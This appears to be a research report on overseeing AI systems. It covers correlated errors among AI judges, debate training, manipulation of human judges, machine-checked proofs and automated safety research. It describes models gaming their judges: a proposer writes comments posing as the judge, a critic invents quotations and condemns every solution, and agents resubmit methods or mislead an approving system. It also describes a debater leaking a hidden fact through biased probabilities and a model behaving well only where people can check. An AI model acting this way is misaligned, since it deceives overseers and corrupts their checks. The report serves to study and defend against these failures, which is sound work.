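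Overlapping mistakes are much worse if the overseer is counting on later checks to catch earlier ones. Suppose five systems look for the same flaw, and each misses it 10% of the time. All five miss it once in 100,000 cases if their misses are independent, but once in ten if they all miss the same cases. Leike and colleagues suggested groups of agents as one way to keep small mistakes from growing, which depends on the agents making different mistakes.

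### Models make the same mistakes

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured shared errors in three models from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Each model judged which of two responses was better and was right 91% to 93% of the time. The correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means they always fail together.

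At 92% accuracy, that correlation means that when one judge is wrong, another is also wrong about 60% of the time, compared with 8% if their errors were independent. By Goldman's ratio for a second expert, a second judge's agreement therefore multiplies the odds that the first was right by about 1.6, compared with 11.5 for independent judges.

A standard formula converts the average correlation $\rho$ among $n$ judges into a number of independent judges:

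$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}.$$

For these three, it gives 1.4. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, and got 2.2. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas equally accurate independent judges would have been right 99.99% of the time. Adding more judges hardly helps, because at the average correlation Kohli found, 0.39, even an unlimited number would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6 independent ones. Some of these errors may be defensible readings, since Kohli deliberately included sentences that people disagree about and took the majority view of 100 people as ground truth.

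The same problem appears on questions with less room for interpretation. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models had the right answer, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. An overseer without legal knowledge could not tell which questions the majority had wrong.

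Panels of AI judges can still be useful. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labelling products for online shops, used 21 combinations of models and prompts as judges. Together they were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent judges, but the panel outperformed every individual judge. Models from the same family shared more errors than models from different families, so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt.

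Weaker models can add independence too. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to six frontier judges, the panel became equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, up from 1.9. The small models made different mistakes from the frontier models, but many more of them. The larger panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, up from 90.0% but below the 93.3% of the three models from different companies.

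These findings matter for chains because an overseer in a chain is often only slightly weaker than the system it checks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models share more of their errors. Hossain and colleagues found that frontier judges' errors correlated strongly with each other but hardly at all with the small models' errors. Successive models from one developer may share even more errors, since they often share data and training methods. Smaller steps between models could therefore make the overseer more skilled in general but less likely to notice the particular mistakes its successor makes. The Elo calculation doesn't include this effect, and nobody has measured it in a real chain.

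### The previous generation as judge

Google DeepMind's 2025 safety plan suggests this kind of chain for AI judges. When developers align a new system (train it to behave as they intend), they could use the already-aligned previous generation as the judge. The plan also assumes that AI abilities will not jump suddenly, so the gap between generations would stay manageable.

Michael Thiessen objected in an online discussion that no fully aligned model exists and said he didn't expect one soon. He thought a new model would be at most as well aligned as the model that judged it, and probably less so. A member of the team behind the plan replied that alignment could get better or worse from one model to the next. A more capable model could be better at finding situations in which a system misbehaves, which would let developers train its successor on a wider range of cases.

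They disagreed more deeply about whether the first system in the chain is sound. Thiessen said that training on human approval already fails because it hides problems without making models care about what people want, and he noted that users can still get around models' safety training fairly easily. The Google DeepMind researcher thought that this training currently works. In the comparison with induction, Thiessen denied both that the first system is sound and that sound systems lead to sound successors. The reply about finding more situations addressed only the second point.

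That reply is convincing for one kind of flaw, misbehaviour in situations that the model's training never covered. A more capable successor could find those situations, and developers could fix the behaviour. But somebody still has to recognise the behaviour as bad, or training will reward it.

To find shared errors, Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of examples whose labels people trust. When each AI system checks the next, those labels would have to come from outside the chain, and for the hardest tasks there may be nobody who can supply them.

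## Training an AI system against a judge it can mislead

In training, a judge's verdicts change which answers the system gives next. A judge may be good enough to assess a fixed set of answers and still be unsafe to use in training, because training makes the errors she overlooks more common.

Here is a made-up example. On some kind of hard question, a system's answers are right 30% of the time, obviously wrong 69% of the time, and wrong in a way the judge never notices 1% of the time. She approves 90% of the right answers, 5% of the obviously wrong ones and all of the convincing wrong ones, so about 93% of her verdicts are correct. Developers then train the system to win her approval, with a penalty for drifting from its original behaviour. In theory, the system that does best under this penalty gives an answer $y$ with probability

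$$\pi_k(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{k\,r(y)},$$

where $\pi_0(y)$ is the answer's original probability, $r(y)$ is how often the judge approves it, and $k$ is larger when the penalty is weaker.

| $k$ | Right answers | Convincing wrong answers | Answers the judge approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 30% | 1% | 31% |
| 5 | 92% | 5% | 88% |
| 20 | 80% | 20% | 92% |
| 40 | 35% | 65% | 96% |
| 60 | 7% | 93% | 99% |

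Accuracy rises at first, because the obvious errors disappear. It then collapses as convincing errors replace right answers, because the judge approves those errors slightly more often. Approval rises throughout, so an overseer who sees only the approval rate can't tell when to stop training. If the judge approved every right answer, convincing errors would never gain on right answers under this formula, although they still could in real training if they were easier to learn.

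Judge hacking occurs when an AI system earns approval by exploiting the judge's systematic errors instead of by being right. The system can do this without intending to. The UK government's AI Security Institute expects the same effect in AI-written safety research, where the remaining mistakes would mostly be those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues found an early case of this with human evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). After RLHF, their models were no better at the tasks, but they were better at convincing people who had only a few minutes to check each answer. The share of wrong answers that people approved rose by 24.1 percentage points on questions about stories and by 18.3 points on programming problems.

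### Adding a critic to the training

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, by a team at Google DeepMind, tests whether a critic can prevent this. The team trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition mathematics problems, using the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a judge that was never updated. The judge could solve about two thirds of the problems by itself, and the model started slightly below that level but soon passed it. The team used an answer key only for measurement, except in one comparison run.

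Without debate, the model (Alice) wrote a solution and the judge voted on it eight times. Alice's reward was the fraction of votes that approved the final answer, so six approvals gave a reward of 0.75. With debate, the same model was also given a different prompt (Bob) to write a short critique before the vote. Bob received the rest of the reward, 0.25 in this example, so the model learned both roles at once.

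The team tracked how well the judge's verdicts matched the answer key with the Matthews correlation coefficient:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \times TN - FP \times FN}{\sqrt{\text{approved} \times \text{rejected} \times \text{right} \times \text{wrong}}}.$$

TP and FP are the numbers of right and wrong solutions the judge approves, and TN and FN are the numbers of wrong and right ones she rejects. The four factors under the root are the numbers of approved, rejected, right and wrong solutions. The MCC is 1 if every verdict is correct and 0 if the verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are right, and a judge approves 65 of the right ones and 10 of the wrong ones. Her MCC is 0.63. If she later approves 69 right solutions and 27 wrong ones, her approval rate rises from 75% to 96%, but her MCC falls to 0.20.

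Something like this happened when the model was trained without debate. The judge's MCC fell steadily, and the model's reward kept rising after its accuracy had started to fall. With debate, the MCC stayed stable for much longer and accuracy stayed near its peak. This is the experiment's most useful finding for an overseer, because without an answer key she can't see when accuracy peaks, so she needs a method that still works if she trains for too long.

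Debate also raised the peak itself, though only slightly. Peak accuracy on problems held out from training was 74.7% with debate, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when the team rewarded the model for matching the answer key. Training on the key shows roughly what a perfect judge could achieve, so the share of the gap that debate recovered is

$$\frac{74.74 - 72.63}{77.30 - 72.63} = \frac{2.11}{4.67} \approx 45\%.$$

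That share is uncertain because both differences are small and only one run used the answer key. If debate's true peak were 73.7%, the lower end of its interval, the share would be 23%. If instead the true peak with the answer key were 75.9%, the lower end of its interval, the share would be 66%.

Without debate, Alice used fairly crude tricks, writing comments in its solutions as if it were the judge or Bob. It did this in about 90% of cases by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all cases by 60%. The judge's responses shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. A person would probably notice a favourable verdict written into the solution being judged, so part of this failure may be specific to language-model judges.

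Two simpler remedies did worse than no remedy. In one, the judge chose between two solutions, and the model learned to exploit the judge's preferences faster. In the other, Alice had to write her solution as short numbered steps. Accuracy peaked lower and later fell more sharply, even though this format gave the judge a series of smaller judgements. The team suspects that the format used up effort the model needed for the mathematics. The result also suggests that small steps aren't enough if nobody tells the judge which step to doubt.

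When the team used only a fifth of the training problems, skill at winning the judge's approval carried over to new problems better than skill at mathematics did. This may be because the judge has the same weaknesses on every problem, whereas each problem needs somewhat different mathematics. Training on a few problems where the judge is easy to fool could therefore lead the system to fool it on many others.

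### What critics learn

A critic can also hack the judge by exploiting its biases. In the team's first experiments, Bob had no word limit, and his critiques grew longer. He soon won on almost every problem because the judge favoured longer arguments. The team then set limits of 50, 100 or 150 words and penalised Bob for exceeding them. The limits restored the balance but also kept him from explaining subtle errors properly. The team thinks judge hacking is probably the default result of training with debate unless developers restrict the players.

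Telling Bob to be honest made no lasting difference. His usual prompt described him as an "Honest Broker" who should confirm correct solutions. He often did so early in training, but he received no reward when the judge approved a solution, and by the end he rarely conceded that one was correct. He behaved the same way when the prompt simply told him to argue against Alice. He pointed out steps she had skipped, and he also quibbled about ambiguities in the problem, which seldom won him a majority of the votes.

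Training also worked when the prompt told Alice to give wrong answers. Alice gave them at first, but training brought its accuracy to about the same peak as before. This is a mild test, as the team says, because a model that had learned to deceive in earlier training might be harder to change than one following a prompt.

Bob behaved worse when the team took away the judge's private reasoning and limited her visible response to fewer than 50 words. He invented quotations from Alice's solution and falsely claimed that Alice had misread the question, using bold type and capital letters for emphasis. The judge often believed him. As the earlier comparison of formats showed, letting Alice reply made the judge more reliable, but Alice used some of the same emphatic formatting in her replies.

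A side experiment gives the most direct evidence about the judge's residual judgement. The team kept Alice fixed and trained Bob with the answer key. Bob learned to classify solutions reasonably well when he was rewarded for doing so himself, but he improved only slowly when he was rewarded for getting the judge to the correct verdict. The team suggests that the judge may have been too hard to persuade, or her verdicts too noisy to learn from. In either case, the limit was partly in the judge, as the circularity objection predicts.

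Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *Research update*, ran a similar experiment with open models. Qwen3-30B-A3B debated competition mathematics before Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker judge. Some debates had one critique, and others added a reply from the proposer and a final critique. Solution accuracy rose in both formats, ending between the levels reached by a lone proposer with this judge and by training on true answers.

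But in the longer format, the judge's verdicts became much less accurate after the first 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language. It also learned to agree with the proposer in its first critique and then declare the solution wrong in its last speech, when the proposer could no longer answer. Using the debaters' own model as a stronger judge slowed this but didn't prevent it.

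The solutions kept improving while the verdicts got worse, probably because training compared several attempts at the same problem. Suppose a judge approves only 20% of right solutions and 5% of wrong ones. The verdicts are nearly useless for deciding whether to accept a particular solution, but right solutions still receive more reward on average than wrong ones, so the model still learns to produce them. A badly misled judge can therefore remain useful for training for a while, even when the verdicts are too unreliable for checking individual solutions. Developers who plan to use the same judge for both can't infer the judge's reliability from the model's progress.

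Wells and colleagues caution that the plots come from one random seed and that they worked harder on the debate prompts than on those for the lone proposer. Their model already solved most of the problems, according to the Google DeepMind team, and had little room to think before answering. These differences, along with the weaker judge, could explain why the judge became less reliable in this experiment but not in Google DeepMind's. In both experiments, the critic had the same incentive and tended to exaggerate. Wells and colleagues suggest penalising critiques that the proposer can show to be spurious, or having both sides give their final statements simultaneously, but they don't know whether these changes would lead to a robust protocol or just to subtler failures.

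It is also unclear whether the critic has to learn. Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, imitated training by generating several outputs and keeping those the judge rated highest. More rounds of debate made the judge harder to mislead, but selecting the critic's outputs as well as the proposer's had no clear further benefit. In preliminary runs, however, the Google DeepMind team found that a critic that never learned did no better than no critic. The difference in methods could matter because selection can only find tricks that a model already sometimes uses, whereas training can teach it new ones. A critic that never learns may be unable to answer those new tricks.

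### The judge's ability or the size of the gap?

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* describes judge hacking as getting worse when the judge is weaker than the model. The handicapped judge's results are consistent with this, but handicapping her both lowered her ability and widened the gap between her and the model. An overseer needs to know which change matters, because even a good judge becomes unsafe as models improve if the problem is the gap, while keeping her close to the model won't be enough if the problem is her own ability.

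Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tried to separate them with small models and school mathematics. Wang trained two models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, against judges of various sizes, in 12 pairings. No pairing raised accuracy on new problems by more than four percentage points on average, though the judges approved a growing share of answers wherever Wang recorded approval. In the worst case, approval rose from 62% to 100% while accuracy fell from 33% to 2%.

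Wang measured how badly training had fooled a judge by comparing the share of wrong answers she approved before ($F_0$) and after ($F$):

$$h = \frac{F - F_0}{1 - F_0}.$$

A judge who first approves 20% of wrong answers and later approves 60% has an $h$ of 0.5, because she now approves half of the errors she used to catch. The gap is the judge's skill at telling right answers from wrong ones minus the model's skill at solving the problems. Before running most of the pairings, Wang picked two comparisons in which the less able judge had the larger gap.

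| Model and judge (billions of parameters) | Judge's lead | Training steps until $h$ reaches 0.5 | $h$ late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 3 | 2.40 | 26 | 0.82 |
| 1.5 and 7 | 1.49 | 90 | 0.41 |
| 0.5 and 1.5 | 1.76 | 19 | 0.98 |
| 1.5 and 3 | 0.99 | 37 | 0.65 |

The 3-billion-parameter judge in the first row was fooled about 3.5 times as fast as the 7-billion-parameter judge in the second, and more deeply. If the gap determined how quickly a judge was fooled, the smaller judge should have taken longer. The other comparison gave the same result. Across all 12 pairings, judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones ended up less deeply fooled (rank correlation −0.69, interval −0.94 to −0.14).

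This is evidence against a simple version of the gap account, but twelve pairings are too few to separate the two explanations formally. In nearly all of them, the judge was also at least as large as the model, whereas human overseers of advanced AI would be in the opposite position. Wang added one judge smaller than its model and found no sign that the gap mattered, but this judge also held out less well than another judge of similar measured skill. Judges of similar size from different companies differed widely, with final values of $h$ between 0.37 and 0.85. A developer therefore can't choose a safe judge by size alone, and testing a judge before training gives only a rough idea of how well it will hold out during training.

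Some of the errors that judges missed were very simple. In one problem, three children draw 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The model worked out each number correctly and then wrote that they add up to 31. The 7-billion-parameter judge, the best in the study, approved this answer. As with the three-line program in the debates about code, the judge probably had the ability to catch the error but didn't use it.

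### Manipulating human judges

Experiments with model judges can't show whether people would fall for such tactics. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested human judges. Two AI debaters argued over who was guilty in a detective story that the judge had not read. One accused the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect, and neither could invent facts.

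The experimenters then rewrote one side's arguments to exploit a known weakness in human judgement. They made the arguments longer, added professional-sounding jargon, included logical fallacies, or repeated an early claim to anchor the judge's view. They rewrote the true side in some cases and the false side in others, and left the opponent's speeches unchanged. Each of the 369 participants judged one debate and earned a small bonus if they named the real culprit.

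The manipulation moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2) towards the side that used it. For example, a judge who would otherwise choose the truth 60% of the time might choose it about 51% of the time if only the liar used these methods. The four types had estimated effects of 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant by itself, so the study supports an overall effect without showing which type causes it.

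The 8.6-point figure could overstate the general effect of manipulation for two reasons. The experimenters kept a manipulated debate only if it changed the verdict of at least one of six language models, which removed the least effective versions. They also manipulated only one side at a time. If both debaters learned the same tricks, the effects might partly cancel, although judges would then be reading two worse arguments. The figure could also be too low, because the manipulations came from written instructions and no model had been trained against human judges. Such training would select for manipulations that change human verdicts, and could find more effective methods.

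Warning judges about bias might help a little. The 30% of participants who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. But noticing the bias may not have caused the difference, since people who already distrusted a side may have been more likely to call it biased.

Judges were also right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. However, there were only four stories, and the true side always spoke first in the same two, so the gap may be due to those two stories being easier rather than to speaking order.

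AI systems are already very persuasive outside debates. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) report in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. In a debate, the honest side would have this skill too, so the skill is a problem for the judge only to the extent that it helps falsehood more than truth. The study did not measure this for AI systems trained to debate.

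### Why the jurors' blind spots should differ

A judge's rare errors matter in debate when debaters can choose which claim the judge sees. Voudouris, a cognitive scientist at UK AISI, identifies this as the main weakness of debate in the talk *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* and proposes juries of people as a partial remedy. The remedy depends on the jurors' errors being relatively uncorrelated, since voting can amplify a bias they share.

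This matters more in training than in an ordinary test, as a small calculation shows. Suppose three people vote on each question and the majority decides. Each person is right 60% of the time on most questions, but only 40% of the time on the tenth of questions that fall in her blind spot. Their errors are otherwise independent.

| | Questions chosen at random | Questions in a blind spot |
|---|---|---|
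| One person | 58% right | 40% right |
| Three people with the same blind spot | 62% | 35% |
| Three people with separate blind spots | 62% | 55% |

The two juries do equally well on random questions, so an overseer who tested them on a fixed set would have no reason to prefer either. Once training has taught the debaters to target a blind spot, the jury with shared biases does worse than one person, while the mixed jury still does better than chance. The mixed jury's advantage comes from the two members who don't have that blind spot, so it disappears if all three share another one that nobody thought to look for.

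Choosing jurors who seem different doesn't ensure that their errors will differ. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) finds error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 among copies of one Qwen3 model on a test of judging responses, so even a huge panel of copies is barely better than one judge. Mixing model families didn't make the errors independent either, which agrees with Hossain and colleagues' findings on frontier models. Human jurors may differ more, but the human panels in Carro's experiment also did badly when most members began with the same false belief.

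The case for human juries is therefore a reasonable prediction that still needs testing under training. UK AISI's research agenda *Cognitive Science* lists several methods as open questions: pooling raters' answers, weighting them by confidence and letting raters discuss them first. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, argue more broadly that researchers have paid too little attention to how people make the judgements that training depends on. Their five bottlenecks include biased judgement, limited attention and the difficulty of checking work beyond one's expertise. A jury could reduce bias, but it can't do much about missing expertise if none of its members understands the subject.

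### Correct verdicts and misleading arguments

Even a judge who always reaches the right verdict may form a false impression of something else. Suppose an AI system argues, correctly, that a new drug lowers blood pressure. Many studies support this claim, and the system picks those in which a rival drug happened to cause side effects. The judge reaches the right verdict on the new drug, but she may also form an unfairly negative view of the rival. Nobody was debating the rival, so no opponent had a reason to correct that view.

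*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* studies this freedom mathematically, in the version of cross-examination that allows for chance. The judge has to tolerate small errors in the probabilities Alice states, because she can only estimate them from a sample. Alice can use this tolerance to pass on information about a hidden fact. If the judge tolerates errors of up to 1/600, Alice could say 50.1% instead of 50% whenever the hidden fact is true, and 49.9% whenever it is false. No single statement would be wrong enough to lose her the debate, but the results over a million steps would show which of the two numbers she had been using, and so whether the fact is true.

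In the model, the information the record reveals about the hidden fact grows in proportion to the number of rounds until nothing remains to be revealed. It also grows with the square of the bias, so halving the bias the judge tolerates cuts the information revealed per round to about a quarter. The proof doesn't show that a human judge would notice the pattern or change her mind because of it.

Training on verdicts doesn't discourage such behaviour, because Alice gets the same reward for every winning argument. The paper's proposed remedy is for Bob to also look for small errors that point the same way across many rounds, and for debaters who keep deviating to lose influence over the outcome. This requires more work from the judge and catches only inaccurate statements, so it would miss the drug example, where every statement was accurate.

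## AI-written research: machine-checked proofs and papers that need expert readers

An overseer usually has no known answer to check AI-written research against, because research aims to find out what nobody knows yet. Mathematics is a partial exception, because a computer can check a proof written in a suitable formal language. Checking most other research still requires a reader who understands it.

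### What a proof assistant checks

Lean is a proof assistant, a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. A small program called the kernel checks that each step of a proof follows from earlier ones by fixed logical rules. The overseer has to trust the kernel, but not whoever wrote the proof. An AI system can find its proof by any method, but persuasive writing, length or obfuscated arguments won't get a bad proof accepted, because the kernel checks every step instead of a sample. Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, present formal proofs as a remedy for language models' unreliability in mathematics.

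Lean proofs can have loopholes, but they are easy to close. An author can leave a gap in a proof by writing "sorry" in place of a step. Quartz (2026) reported that the files for the ten machine-checked results OpenAI published in August 2026 contained no such gaps. An author can also assume extra axioms, but Lean will list every axiom a theorem depends on.

The overseer still has to judge whether the formal statement matches what its author meant. In Lean, subtraction on the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) stops at 0, so 2 − 3 is 0. The statement "a − b is never negative" is therefore provable for natural numbers, although it is false for integers.

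This convention can turn a famous problem into a trivial one. The twin prime conjecture says that infinitely many pairs of primes are two apart, like 11 and 13. Suppose somebody writes it as the statement that for every n, there are two different primes p and q, both larger than n, such that p − q is at least 0 and at most 2. For the integers, this is equivalent to the conjecture. In Lean's natural numbers, p − q is 0 whenever p is smaller than q, so 5 and 11 satisfy the condition on p − q, as does any other pair with the smaller prime first. The statement then follows from the fact that there are infinitely many primes. Lean would correctly accept a short proof of it, but that proof wouldn't prove the twin prime conjecture.

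An overseer who has never heard of the convention could still catch this by trying examples. If Lean confirms that 5 and 11 meet the condition, she can see that something is wrong, because they are six apart. She needs to understand the conjecture, which takes far less ability than proving it.

Other statements are much harder to read. The free group factor problem, open since the 1940s, is a problem in operator algebras, and most people would need graduate study to understand it. If Lean accepted a proof, they would know that some formal statement is true, but not whether it correctly expresses the problem. The overseer may also have to read a long chain of definitions if Lean's library doesn't yet include the concepts involved. And a system rewarded for every proof that Lean accepts would gain from a slightly easier statement, just as it gains from a judge's blind spots. Settling the statement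 before the system starts looking for a proof removes that opportunity.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. The published results include a claimed solution to the free group factor problem.

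About 42% of the main results had a Lean formalization (Techno-Science, *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*, 2026). If each family has one main result, that is about 156 of 372. OpenAI acknowledged that some of the others could contain problems and promised to correct them quickly while keeping earlier versions public (The Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*). A company representative said OpenAI had released about half the results without full verification (Fakti.bg, *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, citing Retraction Watch).

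Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts and revised 14. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI says it found the problems in an internal audit. Lean catches wrong signs in proof steps, which a tired reader can miss.

International Business Times reported that, in the first days, outside mathematicians had not confirmed the best-known claims, and the independent advisory group OpenAI had consulted about the release had not endorsed the findings. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* points out that even after a result is formalized, mathematicians still have to assess its assumptions and significance.

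The number of formalizations doesn't show how many of the formal statements an outside mathematician has compared with the papers. If 3% of 156 statements were subtly wrong (a made-up rate), Lean would have certified about five results that differ from the ones claimed. Catching those errors takes somebody who knows both the field and Lean. For the ten results in August, OpenAI's staff helped write the formal versions and took responsibility for their correctness, according to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. That gives the overseer somebody to hold responsible, but it isn't an independent check.

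Results without a formal proof need expert readers, and the size of the release makes their job harder. If the model produced a convincing but wrong proof for just 1% of the 4,000 problems, there would be 40 wrong results, all candidates for publication, among roughly 216 families without a formalization. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), about an earlier set of research-level proofs, says that correctness is hard to establish without expert review.

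Even experts can struggle to follow AI-written proofs. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. The colleague said that as a journal editor he would have thrown it away. Rejecting an unreadable proof is sensible for a journal, but it doesn't show whether the proof is right. The writer also asked GPT-5.6 Sol about the release, and it called at least one high-profile result a "serious hallucination". This is weak evidence, since a model that can't follow a proof might say the same about a correct one. A Lean proof of a faithful formal statement would establish the result regardless of the bad writing or the chatbot's opinion.

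Lean also can't check whether a result is new. Scientific American reports that mathematicians found one result from OpenAI's Astra model less novel than it first appeared, because its main step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Only people who knew the literature could have noticed this. One of the 2019 paper's coauthors called the result creative but elementary.

### Papers judged by people who had already answered the question

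Experiments on AI systems, like those in most of this report, have no equivalent of Lean. Rerunning the code doesn't show whether the experiment was worth running or whether the conclusion follows. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing for experiments to produce its own paper. An author of each original paper, among the best-informed readers available, then reviewed the agent's version.

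One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables receives data unlike its training data. The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments. The reviewers gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents had AI reviewers too, and these had already made many of the same criticisms.

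| Original author's criticism | AI reviewer's criticism of the same paper |
|---|---|
| A few signals failed, and the paper concludes that no signal can work | Failure of six hand-designed statistics doesn't show there is no advantage |
| The personality traits look hand-picked | The traits are hand-picked and make the test as easy as possible |
| One measure is weak and possibly circular | A fixed word list may measure topic instead of wordiness |
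| The paper adds little to two earlier ones | The methods are off-the-shelf and mostly confirm what people expected |

The experts knew which criticisms were fatal. In the AI reviews, the serious objections were mixed with many minor ones, and the agents gave them all about equal weight. They added caveats and narrowed their claims when they should have started over. In their final reports, both agents cited one outside reviewing tool's recommendation to accept early drafts, although the other reviewers were much more critical.

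These AI reviews would have given an overseer with no expertise nearly all the relevant objections. She would still have had to decide how much each one mattered, which is a smaller task than finding them but requires a sense of what a good paper in the field looks like. The papers also had faults she could have spotted without expertise. Both exceeded the page limit, and one had no figures in its main text.

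The experiment doesn't show that AI reviewers can tell good research from bad. The agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft, but Kirgis and colleagues point out that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as good. The experiment also doesn't show that a reader needs the original authors' knowledge, because nobody with less knowledge reviewed the papers. The original authors knew an AI system had written the papers, and might have preferred their own approach to the question. These biases probably didn't change the verdicts on such poor papers, but they could change the verdict on a paper that was nearly good enough.

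Ordinary peer review would have been a worse standard. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half the accepted papers. So a sandwiching experiment on research papers can't simply treat one expert's verdict as ground truth.

### Safety research with a score

Another approach is to choose research problems where a measurement decides which method works. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had Claude Opus 4.8 agents look for training methods to fix ten faults in small open models:

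- sycophancy
- compliance with jailbreaks (harmful requests disguised to get past safety training)
- prompt injection, or obeying instructions hidden in data
- power seeking
- deception
- hallucination
- social bias
- privacy violations
- reward hacking
- concealing uncertainty

Each fault had three to five benchmarks for the agents to improve. For each benchmark, the score is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

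$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}.$$

A model that goes from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half the gap. The overall score is the geometric mean of these shares, which is lower when progress is uneven. Shares of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.43 but a geometric mean of 0.32. A method that does nothing for one of the benchmarks scores zero overall. The experimenters also disqualified methods that significantly harmed performance on tests of knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

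The agents never saw the test questions, and an additional benchmark stayed hidden from them altogether. For all ten faults, the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The methods chosen for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They reduced the bad behaviour in nearly all audits in which another AI system tried to provoke it over several turns of conversation.

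For comparison, 28 researchers with experience in AI safety worked for up to eight hours and submitted 30 ideas for seven of the faults. The best agent-written method beat the best human idea on all seven. But the researchers could not see any results or revise their ideas, while the agents' best method was picked from roughly 150 scored attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison.

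An overseer can choose among these methods without understanding any of them, which spares her a lot of work when there are 1,601 to read. As with Lean, she still has to judge whether the test measures what she cares about. But a benchmark covers only a sample of situations that somebody thought to include, while a faithful theorem covers every case it mentions. When agents had only one benchmark to improve, their methods did not generalize well. Using several benchmarks helps somewhat, because a trick that works on one may fail on another, but it can't catch a fault that nobody has written a test for.

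Chen and colleagues also say they don't know whether the improvements would survive extensive later training on other tasks, or whether the methods damage unmeasured abilities. In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and brought it to 65% on an audit covering all ten faults, compared with 72% for the released model. But Sonnet chose the training data to do well on that audit, so the 65% is not an independent test.

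The experimenters also had to check for cheating. A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In most of these, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. In others, agents had copied a benchmark's format into the training data or tried to mislead the AI system that approved proposals. None of the flagged attempts became a reported method. However, Claude Opus 4.8 confirmed the cheating, and the agents were the same model. Copies of a model tend to miss the same things, so the true rate could be higher.

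### Can people evaluate AI-written safety research?

Much safety research has no score of this kind. For example, no score can settle whether a test for deception reveals anything about real use, or whether the evidence as a whole shows that a new system is safe to release. If AI systems do this work, people have to be able to tell good work from bad.

Jan Leike has argued for years that overseers can verify AI-written research. Buteau's *Lessons from Jan Leike* quotes him as finding it much easier to tell whether an alignment idea is promising than to come up with a good one. *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* extends this claim to academic research in general, including alignment research.

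Leike's *Alignment is not solved* (2026) argues more narrowly that developers need only a system that is about as good at alignment research as they are and trustworthy enough to continue the work of aligning a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than people. He expects developers to be able to understand what that system does because it is working in their own field. Leike admits that his team made little progress in 2025 on "hard fuzzy tasks", where success is difficult to define. He suggests working around them by making more of the research measurable, letting models try many ideas and keeping the best findings, and having models replicate the most interesting results many times.

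In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) distinguishes two ways of evaluating research. A reader can judge a string theory textbook by studying its claims, or by looking at who wrote it and how other experts reviewed it. These are much like Goldman's choices for a novice, but when the author is an AI system, developers can also experiment on it. Suppose they can check its answers to physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2, but not level 3. They can train it on level 1, test whether it stays reliable on level 2, and use the result to predict how it will do on level 3. This method fails if the system deliberately behaves well only where people can check.

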